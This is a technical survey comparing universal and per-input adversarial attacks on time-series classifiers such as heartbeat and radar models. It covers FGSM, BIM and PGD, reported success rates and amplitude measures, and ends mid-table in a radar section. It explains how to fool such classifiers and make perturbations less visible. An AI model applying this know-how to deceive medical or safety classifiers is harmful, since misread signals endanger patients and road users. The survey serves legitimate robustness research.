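# Universal and instance-specific adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers: success rates, amplitude and physical delivery

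## How the two kinds of attack work and how they are measured

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage across a patient's chest, the power a house draws each hour or the waveform of a spoken word. A time-series classifier is a model that assigns a label to such a list, for instance "normal" or "arrhythmia". Researchers have built these classifiers to mine health records, detect electricity theft and monitor roads, and many of them are neural networks. As with neural networks that classify images, adding a small, carefully computed signal to the input can often make them return a wrong label, even when a person comparing the original and altered curves would see almost no difference.

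In an instance-specific attack, the attacker computes the added signal afresh for every input. The attacker can instead compute one fixed signal in advance and add it to every input. If that signal changes the classifier's output on a large share of inputs, it is called a universal perturbation. Universal perturbations have a practical advantage on live data because they are ready before the input begins. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* that with streaming speech, an attacker cannot compute a signal-dependent perturbation until the recording is over, when it is too late to mix it in.

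Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) formalized the problem for time series in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. A series X = [x₁, …, xₙ] is an ordered set of n real values. A trained model f maps it to a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the label. An adversarial example is a second series X′ that receives a different label although its distance from X is at most ε. This amplitude budget, ε, is meaningful only with a specified distance measure. The usual measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change at any single moment, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

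In their standard form, both kinds of attack assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's architecture and weights. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) notes that this full access makes gradient-based attacks possible. A network's loss measures how badly its output fits a given label. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, using the same backpropagation that trains the network. The gradient shows, for each moment, whether raising or lowering the measurement would increase the loss. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) also gives the attacker the training data and describes that as a worst case. A universal attack usually needs some such data, because the attacker has to use sample inputs to find a signal that will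 work on other inputs. An instance-specific attack needs the complete input that it will alter, and time to run.

### Attacks on one input at a time

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the input and y its label. The attack shifts every measurement by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is provably the most damaging perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to x, and a full step of ε may go beyond that region.

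Two years later Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x, moves every value by a small α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result so that no value lies more than ε from where it began, computes a new gradient there, and goes on. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is the same procedure with a random starting point:

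1. Pick a random series x⁰ within ε of the original x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current series xᵗ.
3. Move every measurement by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, and return to step 2 until the loss stops rising or the steps run out.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection is nothing more than clipping. A proposed value zᵢ becomes min{xᵢ + ε, max{xᵢ − ε, zᵢ}}. Suppose a measurement starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, and (to keep the arithmetic short) the random start leaves it there. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. Under an ℓ2 budget the projection acts on the whole perturbation: if its norm exceeds ε, the attacker shrinks it by a common factor until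 the norm equals ε. (The word "descent" is a convention; the attacker climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.)

To check how good PGD's results are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima. They also called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, a term unrelated to universal perturbations. These experiments, from 2017, used images, and even for images the restarts could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Kurakin and colleagues warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

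BIM's extra steps make it more effective than FGSM on time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network, a deep convolutional model, on the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series. With ε = 0.1 for both attacks, FGSM reduced the model's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. They also noticed that short series were harder to attack. The second most resistant dataset had only 24 measurements per series. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of n measurements with weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ perturbation can move the score by ε·m·n, so longer series allow larger changes. This may explain the pattern, but three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated, and length is not the obvious explanation for those.

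These methods all came from image research. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* criticizes earlier work for applying FGSM, BIM and PGD without considering what is specific to time series, where stealthy perturbations are harder to make. *GENADA* (2026), which proposes a generative attack on time-series classifiers, still treats all three as the standard first-order baselines.

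### One signal for every input

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, posed the universal problem for images. They asked for one vector v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε  and  Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over inputs x from the distribution that the classifier faces, and δ is the highest failure rate the attacker will accept. The second condition does not involve the true label.

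The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of sample inputs one by one. It skips any input whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra perturbation that would carry x + v across the decision boundary, adds this to v, and projects the sum back into the budget. It makes several passes and stops when v changes the labels of a large enough share of the sample. They computed the extra perturbation with DeepFool, a method that repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and steps to the approximate boundary. A different order of inputs gives a different v, and the algorithm is not designed to find the smallest v that would work.

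Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, pointed out that this loop need not converge and that running DeepFool on every input makes it slow. Their alternative treats v as the unknown in an ordinary optimisation problem: maximise

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v)  subject to  ‖v‖ ≤ ε

over N sample inputs. Each iteration draws a small batch, averages the gradient over the batch, moves v uphill and projects. This is PGD again, except that one perturbation collects the gradients of many inputs.

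The average loss is a flawed objective because the usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so one very large loss can outweigh many moderate ones. In a two-class problem, for example, a loss above about 0.69 means a wrong label. On four inputs, a perturbation with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 40 averages about 10.4 but fools the classifier only once, while one with a loss of 2 on each input averages 2 and fools it four times. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each input's loss at a value β. With β = 3, the averages become 1.125 and 2, so maximising the average favours the perturbation that fools the classifier more often.

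The choice between such methods also has large effects on one-dimensional signals, so a success rate for "the universal attack" is hard to interpret unless the method is named. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers of street sounds with a version of the summing algorithm and with their own gradient method, which minimises the loudness of v plus a penalty that stays high while the correct class outscores every other class. They computed each perturbation on 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others. Against one convolutional network, the summed perturbation changed 91.1% of the labels on the training clips but only 41.2% on the test clips, while the gradient method reached 90.0% and 87.6%. The gradient method's signal was also about 5 dB stronger, which accounts for some of the gap, though against another network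 it did better with a signal about 6 dB weaker. When the gradient method used only one clip to compute a signal, the resulting signals changed 69.8% of the test labels on average.

Some variants take the principal component of many single-input perturbations, a method from radio. Others shift v by a random time at each training step so that it does not have to start at the same time as the input. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) reports that a slight timing shift neutralises baseline attacks.

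### Why the best universal perturbation cannot win at equal budget

Let S be the set of all perturbations within the budget, and let u be the best universal perturbation in S. Take any one input xᵢ. The instance-specific attacker may choose any member of S for it, and u is a member of S. So the best perturbation for xᵢ alone does at least as much damage as u does:

L(xᵢ + u) ≤ max over δ in S of L(xᵢ + δ)

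This holds for each of the N inputs, and therefore for the average:

max over v in S of (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v)  ≤  (1/N) Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(xᵢ + δ)

The argument also holds if L is replaced by a function that equals 1 when the attack succeeds on xᵢ and 0 when it fails, and the inequality then compares success rates. Shafahi and colleagues likewise call the universal attack a more constrained version of the per-instance one, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, describe universality as a constraint that the perturbation not depend on the input. A class-specific universal perturbation, which uses one fixed signal for each true class, is less constrained than a single universal signal but more constrained than a per-instance perturbation.

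The proof covers only optimal attacks, but experiments compare search procedures that are not optimal, so a thorough universal search can still beat a careless instance-specific one. Suppose a classifier takes a single measurement as input and returns label B when it lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and label A everywhere else. The input is 0 and ε is 1. If the gradient is positive, FGSM moves the input to 1.0, past the B region, and fails, while a fixed shift of 0.5 succeeds. When a universal perturbation outperforms an instance-specific attack at equal budget, the result therefore reflects the searches used, not the limits of the two kinds of attack. An attacker can avoid this shortfall by trying the universal perturbation u on every input as well as the perturbation PGD found, and keeping the better of the two. This takes little extra computation and can never do worse than u alone.

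S must also be the same set for every input. If a study fixes the perturbation's strength relative to the signal only on average, a fixed v is stronger relative to quiet inputs than to loud ones, and the comparison is no longer between equal budgets.

A small linear classifier shows how much the constraint limits an attack. Each series has four measurements, and the weights are (1, −1, 1, −1). The score is the weighted sum of the measurements, and its sign decides the label. Ten series score +0.8 and ten score −0.8. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.25, an attacker can shift a score by at most 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. An instance-specific attacker adds (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) to each series with a positive score, which lowers the score from +0.8 to −0.2. The attacker adds (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) to each series with a negative score, which raises it from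 −0.8 to +0.2, so all twenty labels flip.

A universal perturbation shifts all twenty scores by the same amount in the same direction. A downward shift of more than 0.8 flips the ten positive series and makes the ten negative ones more negative. An upward shift does the reverse. Either way, only ten of the twenty flip, even at ε = 25. For those ten, the universal attack needs no more amplitude than the instance-specific one, since anything above 0.2 is enough for both. No amplitude flips the other ten as well unless the attacker may use two signals and knows which class each series belongs to.

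In this example, the summing algorithm processes a positive series first and sets v just past (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), which flips all the positive series. It then reaches a negative series, which v has pushed further from the decision boundary, and adds a correction twice as large in the opposite direction. The negative series now flip, but the positive ones return to their original label. The next pass undoes this again, so if the attacker requires a success rate of 90%, the loop never ends. Gradient ascent starts at v = 0, where the gradients from the two classes cancel exactly. As soon as a batch contains more of one class than the other, v moves to one side and stays there, with half of the labels changed.

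When the classes are unequal in size, the maximum success rate of a one-sided perturbation depends on its direction. If a classifier correctly labels 95 normal heartbeats and 5 arrhythmias, a perturbation that pushes heartbeats towards the arrhythmia class can change at most 95% of the labels, and one that pushes them towards the normal class can change at most 5%. An attacker might well want the second result, in which arrhythmias are labelled normal.

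For a linear classifier with more than two classes, the limit on how many labels a universal perturbation can change is higher. If class k has the score wₖ·x + bₖ, adding a perturbation v changes that score by wₖ·v. Inputs already assigned to the class with the largest wₖ·v keep their label, because that class already had the highest score and no other class gains more. With K equally common classes, a universal perturbation can therefore change at most a share 1 − 1/K of the labels, which is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. A perturbation with a small budget may not reach this limit. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all classes at once.

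Neural networks need not behave this way. If a classifier's label alternated in regular bands along some direction, a v that shifted every input by one band would change every label. In practice, networks seem to behave more like the linear case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that their universal perturbations sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, and hypothesised that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Park and colleagues write that perturbations without a chosen target generally push most examples towards one common label. The attack then fails on inputs that already have that label.

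### How large a perturbation is

An ℓ∞ budget limits how far any one measurement may move, and an ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation. A perturbation of ±0.1 at each of 100 measurements has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1. A single spike of height 1 has the same ℓ2 norm but ten times the ℓ∞ norm. If the series grows to 400 measurements, the ±0.1 perturbation keeps its ℓ∞ norm but its ℓ2 norm doubles, so ℓ2 budgets for series of different lengths are not directly comparable.

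Neither norm takes account of how strong the original signal is. Engineers who work with sound and radio prefer a ratio in decibels, and Coda and colleagues define it as

10 · log₁₀(Pₓ / Pᵥ)

where Pₓ is the power of the clean signal, that is the mean of its squared values, and Pᵥ is the power of the perturbation. Most papers call this the signal-to-noise ratio, but the "noise" is the attack, and signal-to-perturbation ratio is the clearer name. A higher value means a weaker perturbation. Abdoli and colleagues write 20 · log₁₀ of a ratio of root-mean-square values, and confusingly call those values "power". Since power is the square of the root-mean-square value, both formulas give the same number.

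The ℓ∞ limit on a perturbation, ε, can be converted to decibels relative to the signal. A series with mean zero and variance one has power 1, and a perturbation of ±0.1 at every time step has power 0.01, so the perturbation lies 20 dB below the signal. On the same scale, ±0.25 lies about 12 dB below and ±0.05 about 26 dB below, and each halving of the amplitude adds 6 dB. These figures assume that the perturbation reaches the ℓ∞ limit at every time step, which FGSM perturbations normally do. A PGD perturbation may not, and then it lies further below the signal than ε alone would imply. Some studies instead state the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the norm of the input, which can also be converted. Hayes and Danezis used 4%, which is 28 dB below the signal.

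Abdoli and colleagues add a measure of relative peak loudness, the largest value of the perturbation in decibels minus the largest value of the signal in decibels. It behaves like an ℓ∞ norm, and unlike the ratio of powers, it falls as the attack gets quieter. If the series of unit variance peaks at 3, the ±0.1 perturbation scores −29.5 dB on peak loudness and +20 dB on the ratio of powers. The spike of height 1 also scores +20 dB on power if the series has 100 measurements, but −9.5 dB on peak loudness. For audio, Abdoli and colleagues regard power ratios above roughly 20 dB as acceptable and cite a range from −15 to −45 dB of relative peak loudness as tolerable to the ear. Electrocardiograms and vibration signals are not judged by ear, so these thresholds do not apply to them.

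In image research of the 2010s, universal perturbations were larger than those made for a single image. Shafahi and colleagues observed in 2018 that universal attacks on a standard image collection typically used ε = 10, on pixel values from 0 to 255, while ε = 2 was often enough to attack a single image. Later work started out expecting the same difference, but these image results are not evidence about time series.

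### How often an attack succeeds

"Success rate" has at least three meanings in this literature. The oldest for universal perturbations, used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and later by Abdoli and colleagues, is the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. Coda and colleagues consider only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, and report the share of those that it then gets wrong. Others report the error rate under attack, which is one minus accuracy. Hayes and Danezis use two of these measures in the same paper, defining a universal perturbation by changed labels but reporting error rates.

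Suppose a two-class classifier labels 80 of 100 series correctly. An attack changes the labels of 40 of these 80 and of 5 of the 20 misclassified series. Because there are only two classes, those 5 labels become correct.

| Definition | Calculation | With the attack | Without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% | 0% |
| Originally correct label changed | 40 / 80 | 50% | 0% |
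| One minus accuracy | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% | 20% |

Depending on the definition, the same attack on the same data has a success rate between 45% and 55%. Which definition gives the highest figure can also change. An attack that flipped every label would score 100% on the first two definitions but only 80% on the third, the error rate, because it would also correct the classifier's 20 mistakes. This gap widens as the classifier gets less accurate. At 60% accuracy, flipping every label gives an error rate of 60%.

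Whether an attack corrects mistakes depends partly on which label it works against. An attacker who uses the true label pushes a misclassified series further into error. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues perturbed the test series without using their true labels, so the attack worked against the model's own prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. They also report the fall in accuracy, which is a fourth way to count. In the example, accuracy drops from 80% to 45%, which is a fall of 35 percentage points or a relative fall of 44%. They report average falls of 43.2% and 56.89% but don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative falls.

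One minus accuracy needs the most care, because it counts errors the classifier would have made anyway as successes for the attack. One of the image classifiers in Hayes and Danezis had a clean accuracy of 71.03%, so its error rate was almost 29% before any attack. The success rate of targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen label, can also be above zero without an attack. Park and colleagues measure the share of inputs that end up with the target label, and with ten equally common classes, an accurate classifier already gives that label to a tenth of them.

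A perturbation that succeeds in a digital test, where software adds it to stored data, may fail in a physical test, where a real sensor or receiver has to pick it up. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the "destruction rate" to measure this loss. It is the share of successfully attacked inputs, meaning those classified correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it, that are classified correctly again once the perturbed input has passed through a camera. If 40 perturbed series fool the classifier in software and 30 of those are classified correctly after passing through a sensor, the destruction rate is 75%. The rate excludes inputs on which the digital attack failed, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low destruction rate.

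## The UCR archive: both attacks at the same amplitude on 54 datasets

The two attacks are simplest to compare on stored data, because nothing delays or weakens the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. The UCR archive grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 by 2015 and 128 by 2018 (*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, 2018). It includes heartbeats, food spectra, hand gestures and the power drawn by kitchen appliances. In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (2021), Rathore, Basak and colleagues ran a universal attack, FGSM and BIM on the 54 datasets of the 2015 archive that have more than two classes. Each attack could change any measurement by at most ε = 0.1. The tests were digital and used the residual networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had already trained. All accuracies are for test series.

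Leaving out the 31 two-class datasets probably helps the universal attack, since one fixed signal can usually change a larger share of the labels when there are more classes.

### How the search for the universal signal works

Rathore and colleagues build one signal, U, from the training series with a version of the summing algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. As in the original, U starts at zero, and the search skips any series that the network already mislabels when the current U is added. Their version also skips series that the network mislabels before any attack and series on which FGSM, with the full budget, fails to fool the network. For each remaining series, it tries steps of different sizes along the gradient of the loss and adds to U the smallest one that makes the network mislabel the series. The original used DeepFool to find this step. The search ends when the network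 mislabels 90% of the series, or after ten passes.

Rathore and colleagues call the series that withstand FGSM "hard" and leave them out of the search, which removes most of the training data on some datasets. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats, FGSM lowered test accuracy from 93.5% to 73.2%, so it fooled the network on roughly a fifth of the series that the network had classified correctly. If the training series behave similarly, the search used about a fifth of them. The finished U can still fool the network on a skipped series, but the search doesn't optimize for that.

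The stopping rule also works poorly on datasets with few classes. With three equally common classes, a signal that drives every series into one class causes errors on 67% of them, so the search never reaches 90% this way and runs for all ten passes. During those passes, later corrections can undo earlier ones, and the published algorithm doesn't save the best U found so far. A more careful search might therefore have found stronger universal signals.

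### Accuracy after each attack

The table gives the percentage of test series that the network still labelled correctly. The last row is calculated from the results of Rathore and colleagues, with each dataset counted equally.

| Dataset | Before attack | Universal | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 93.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 0 |
| ECG5000 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 32 |
| FaceAll | 85.5 | 85.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 |
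| Two_Patterns | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| Mean of all 54 (arithmetic) | 80.2 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 16.0 |

On average, the universal signal lowered the network's accuracy by 37.5 percentage points, FGSM by 49.5 and BIM by 64.1. A single signal fixed in advance therefore caused a little under 60% of the drop that BIM caused by computing a new perturbation for every series. The gap between the two attacks is larger in median accuracy than in mean accuracy. Under BIM, median accuracy was 1.8% and 14 datasets fell to zero accuracy, while under the universal attack the median was 33.6% and no dataset fell below 3.1%. Mean accuracy under BIM is much higher than the median because BIM hardly worked on a few datasets, such as Two_Patterns.

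The gap between the two attacks varies greatly across datasets. On Symbols, the universal attack left accuracy at 74.9% and BIM left it at 7.3%. On Adiac, the figures were 3.1% and 0.5%, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by computing a separate perturbation for each series. The universal attack did better than FGSM on 10 of the 54 datasets.

The universal attack lowered accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets. Accuracy rose slightly on two and stayed the same to the last published decimal on seven. A signal that altered labels would usually shift accuracy a little, so U may have been zero or close to it on those seven. The algorithm leaves U at its starting value if every training series is either already mislabelled or resistant to FGSM. DiatomSizeReduction, one of the seven, has only 16 training series, and FGSM had no effect on its test accuracy either. If this inference is right,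 the search made little or no progress on the seven datasets, and their unchanged accuracies are weak evidence about whether a good universal signal exists.

Where the search worked, it needed little data. On Fish, Rathore and colleagues computed U from less than 10% of the training series, and the network then mislabelled 70% of the test series. When they used all the training data, it mislabelled about 87%. Both success rates are one minus accuracy, so they also count errors the network would have made without the attack, but it mislabelled only 2.3% of the series before the attack.

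The average falls in accuracy that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reported for all 85 datasets are somewhat smaller than those on the 54. Their result for Beef, a set of meat spectra, suggests that they too were counting percentage points. The network labelled 23 of the 30 test series correctly before the attack. A fall of 66.7 percentage points under BIM leaves exactly 3 correct, whereas a relative fall of 66.7% would leave 7.7.

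Rathore and colleagues' BIM left no series in Beef correctly classified, with the same network and ε. The labels each group used may explain the difference. Rathore and colleagues pushed every series away from its true class, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues pushed each one away from the class the network had predicted, so 3 of the 7 series it had misclassified could have ended up in the right class.

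### Signs of a collapse into one class

If a universal signal pushes every series into the same one of three equally common classes, accuracy falls to 33.3%. Accuracy under the universal attack was exactly 33.3% on two datasets with three classes: SmallKitchenAppliances (kettle, microwave and toaster) and Meat, whose classes appear in a figure in Ismail Fawaz (2020), *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*.

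A second result for Meat fits the same explanation. Rathore and colleagues also ran a targeted form of FGSM, in which the attacker tries to obtain each wrong label in turn, and it succeeded in 33.3% of attempts. Suppose there are 60 series, 20 from each of three classes, and the network gives every perturbed series the same label regardless of the target. Each series has two wrong labels to try, so there are 120 attempts. One attempt succeeds for each of the 40 series that don't belong to that label's class, and none succeeds for the 20 that do, which gives a success rate of 40 in 120, or 33.3%.

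The collapse is still an inference, because Rathore and colleagues report accuracies but not the labels the network returned. A signal that left one class alone and swapped the other two would also produce 33.3%. The figure could also be a coincidence, since the universal attack left 33.3% accuracy on OliveOil too, which has four classes and so an even share of 25%.

Datasets with more classes give mixed evidence that the network collapses into giving every series the same label. Accuracy fell to 27.5% on CinC_ECG_torso, which has four classes, and to 15.1% on InlineSkate, which has seven. These figures are close to the 25% and 14% that such a collapse would produce if the classes were equal in size. On WordsSynonyms, which has 25 classes, accuracy fell only to 44.5%, far above the 4% expected if the network gave every series the label of an average-sized class. A confusion matrix, which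 counts how often the network gives each label to series of each true class, would show whether the collapse occurred on any of these datasets.

A collapsed network is of no practical use, because it does no better than a baseline that always predicts the most common class, whose error rate UCR publishes for each dataset. The collapse would also be easy to notice, since an operator who saw a monitor report "kettle" for every appliance in the house would suspect a fault even if the curves looked normal.

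### Trace, where the universal attack beat BIM

On one dataset, Trace, the ranking is reversed. The network labelled every test series correctly before the attacks, and its accuracy fell to 34% under the universal signal, 58% under FGSM and 52% under BIM. Because it made no errors beforehand, every definition of success gives the same rates, 66% for the universal signal and 48% for BIM.

The universal signal U therefore fooled the network on at least 18% of the series that BIM failed on. An ideal instance-specific attack can never do worse than a universal one at the same budget, because it could use the same signal, so the result on Trace shows a weakness in BIM's search. An attacker who tried both signals on each series and kept whichever worked would have left at most 34% correct.

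BIM's settings may partly explain this. Rathore and colleagues used ten steps of 0.05 (ε/2). Because BIM starts from the original value and clips changes at ±0.1, each measurement can only change by −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 or 0.1. PGD's random starting point would have varied these amounts.

Another possible cause is an uninformative gradient. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the loss is so close to zero that the computed gradient may be zero or mostly rounding error, and its sign then gives no useful direction. A universal signal avoids this problem because it comes from other series, whose gradients were informative. This would also explain why U fooled the network on at least 24% of the test series that had withstood FGSM, even though the search for U had skipped training series that withstood FGSM. Nobody has published a rerun of BIM on Trace that would separate the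 two causes.

Smaller steps alone do not seem to be enough. In *SWAP*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) attacked InceptionTime, another convolutional classifier, on the 128 datasets of the 2018 archive, also with a limit of 0.1. Their BIM took 1,000 steps of 0.0005 and changed the label of 43.5% of the series, slightly fewer than the 45.2% that FGSM changed in one step. Their own method, which tries to raise the score of the second-ranked class just above that of the first while leaving the other scores as they were, changed 53.4%. BIM therefore missed at least a tenth of the series that an attacker could have changed within the same limit.

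The effect of ε is another sign that the searches were incomplete. Raising ε should never weaken an ideal attack, because every perturbation allowed under a small ε is also allowed under a larger one. But Rathore and colleagues found that, on Car and most other datasets, both FGSM and BIM stopped improving beyond some value of ε and sometimes got slightly worse. They suggest that a very large perturbation distorts the series so much that the network picks a class at random. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues saw the decline only for FGSM on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, where BIM brought accuracy almost to zero. With a larger ε, FGSM's single step is more likely to overshoot.

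The 26.7-point difference in mean accuracy between the universal attack and BIM is therefore specific to these two search methods. It would widen with a better instance-specific attack and narrow with a better universal one.

### A universal attack without gradients

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) tested newer classifiers at the same ε of 0.1 on all 128 datasets. Each classifier uses one of three encoders, Series2Vec, TS2Vec or TS-TCC, which learns from unlabelled series to turn each one into a short list of numbers. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier, then assigns the label.

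The thesis uses "universal" in the usual sense of one signal added to every test series, but its search for that signal differs greatly from that of Rathore and colleagues. Kroll's search uses no gradients and needs only the labels the model returns. Kroll set aside 15% of each training set for the attacker and used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate signals and combines them over many generations. A new candidate replaces its parent if it changes more of the model's labels on the attacker's series. Kroll also smoothed the signals to make them harder to notice.

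| Encoder | Universal | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 21.6 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| TS2Vec | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| TS-TCC | 7.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

The figures are average falls in accuracy, in percentage points. On Series2Vec, the universal attack reduced accuracy slightly more than PGD did, even though PGD could use the gradients and fit a perturbation to each series. As on Trace, PGD's instance-specific search therefore failed to find the most damaging perturbations, here on average across the archive. The margin is small given that Kroll ran each combination once and the falls varied widely between datasets.

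On TS-TCC, BIM was weaker than FGSM, and on TS2Vec the three attacks were practically equal, although Kroll writes that they always ranked in the expected order, with FGSM weakest and PGD strongest. Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust encoder. There is some reason to doubt this, because perturbations computed on TS-TCC lowered TS2Vec's accuracy by 6.1 points, more than the 5.5 points from PGD run on TS2Vec itself. Perturbations are normally weaker against a model they weren't computed on. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tried their BIM perturbations on a second type of network, accuracy fell by an average of 42.8%, against 56.89% on the original network. So TS2Vec's gradients were probably a poor guide for PGD, and a stronger attack might show that the encoder is less robust than it appears.

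### What a change of 0.1 looks like on a plot

Rathore and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues say they chose ε = 0.1 "heuristically", following work on images. Neither group asked people to look for the changes.

When a series is scaled to a standard deviation of one, as Kroll did, an ε of 0.1 is 2.5 mm on a plot that is 10 cm tall and covers four standard deviations. FGSM moves nearly every point by that distance, and where the sign of the gradient flips between two neighbouring points, they move 5 mm further apart or closer together. This might pass for ordinary variation on a jagged record of power use, but it would be obvious on a smooth food spectrum. Short series can need a larger ε. On ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 measurements per series, both attacks needed at least 0.3, or 7.5 mm on the same scale, to work on the example that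 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted.

Small changes are easier to see in time series than in images. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, changed one pixel of a photograph and one point of a heart trace by the same relative amount, about 38%. The pixel is hard to find, but the altered point stands out as a spike. Dong and colleagues likewise describe sawtooth patterns with sharp peaks in series attacked with FGSM.

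Perturbations with the same limit on each measurement can also differ widely in total size. Dong and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in all their tests, where successful FGSM perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.98 and successful BIM perturbations 1.13. A version of their own method that penalises size reduced this to 0.54 and still changed 52.3% of the labels. Rathore and colleagues give only the ℓ∞ limit, so their universal signals may have been smaller overall than the FGSM perturbations, which use the full 0.1 almost everywhere. This could partly explain the universal attack's lower success.

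Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, argue that FGSM perturbations are visible because they keep the same sign over long stretches, which shifts whole sections of the curve up or down like a square wave. Their attack concentrates on the segment that best distinguishes a class from the others and makes the perturbation elsewhere about a tenth as strong. It then removes the low-frequency components, leaving rapid oscillations.

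Gu and colleagues compared it with six other attacks on three UCR datasets and three classifiers. Its success rates were similar to those of the best alternatives, with perturbations about 17.4% smaller in ℓ2 size. Against one network on heartbeats, it succeeded on 83.5% of the series and PGD on 84.6%, while the strength of the slow components fell from 4.10 with PGD to 2.27. They measured visibility by such distances, without testing human viewers, and used a budget of 0.25, so the results do not show that a perturbation of 0.1 is invisible.

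Another weakness of a universal signal is that it is the same every time, so averaging many attacked series and subtracting the average of clean ones will recover it, even if it is too faint to see in any single plot. Hiding the signal in rapid wiggles would also make it depend on exact timing. The slowest component that Gu and colleagues keep repeats every eight measurements, so a delay of four measurements would turn its peaks into troughs. In a digital test, the signal always lines up with the series.

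## Ultra-wideband radar: ten times the amplitude, and the cost of bad timing

An attacker who sends a perturbation to a radar by radio cannot choose when the receiver starts recording, so the perturbation will usually arrive too early or too late. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani measured how much bad timing weakens an attack. They ran universal and instance-specific attacks with perfect timing, then added realistic constraints to the universal attack one at a time.

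An ultra-wideband radar emits pulses that last a few nanoseconds and records the echoes. An obstacle's shape, material and size distort the pulse, so the echo can reveal what the obstacle is as well as where it is. Guesmi and Alouani used a 3–4 GHz radar to record echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus over three months. Each recording has 660 measurements, taken at 7.69 billion per second, so it lasts about 86 nanoseconds. That is enough time for an echo to return from 13 metres away.

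The classifier is a small one-dimensional network with three convolutional layers and about 90,000 weights. After training on 800 echoes, it labelled 292 of the 294 test echoes correctly (99.31%). All the attacks are white-box. Success rate here is one minus accuracy, so an attack that did nothing would score 0.7%.

### How much amplitude each attack needs

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for attacks with perfect timing. One universal attack builds its signal from PGD steps and the other from FGSM steps. A dash marks an amplitude with no reported result.

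| ε | PGD | FGSM | Universal (PGD-based) | Universal (FGSM-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 64 | – | – |
| 0.002 | 87 | 93 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 96 | 98 | – | – |
| 0.007 | 98 | 98 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 57 | 69 |
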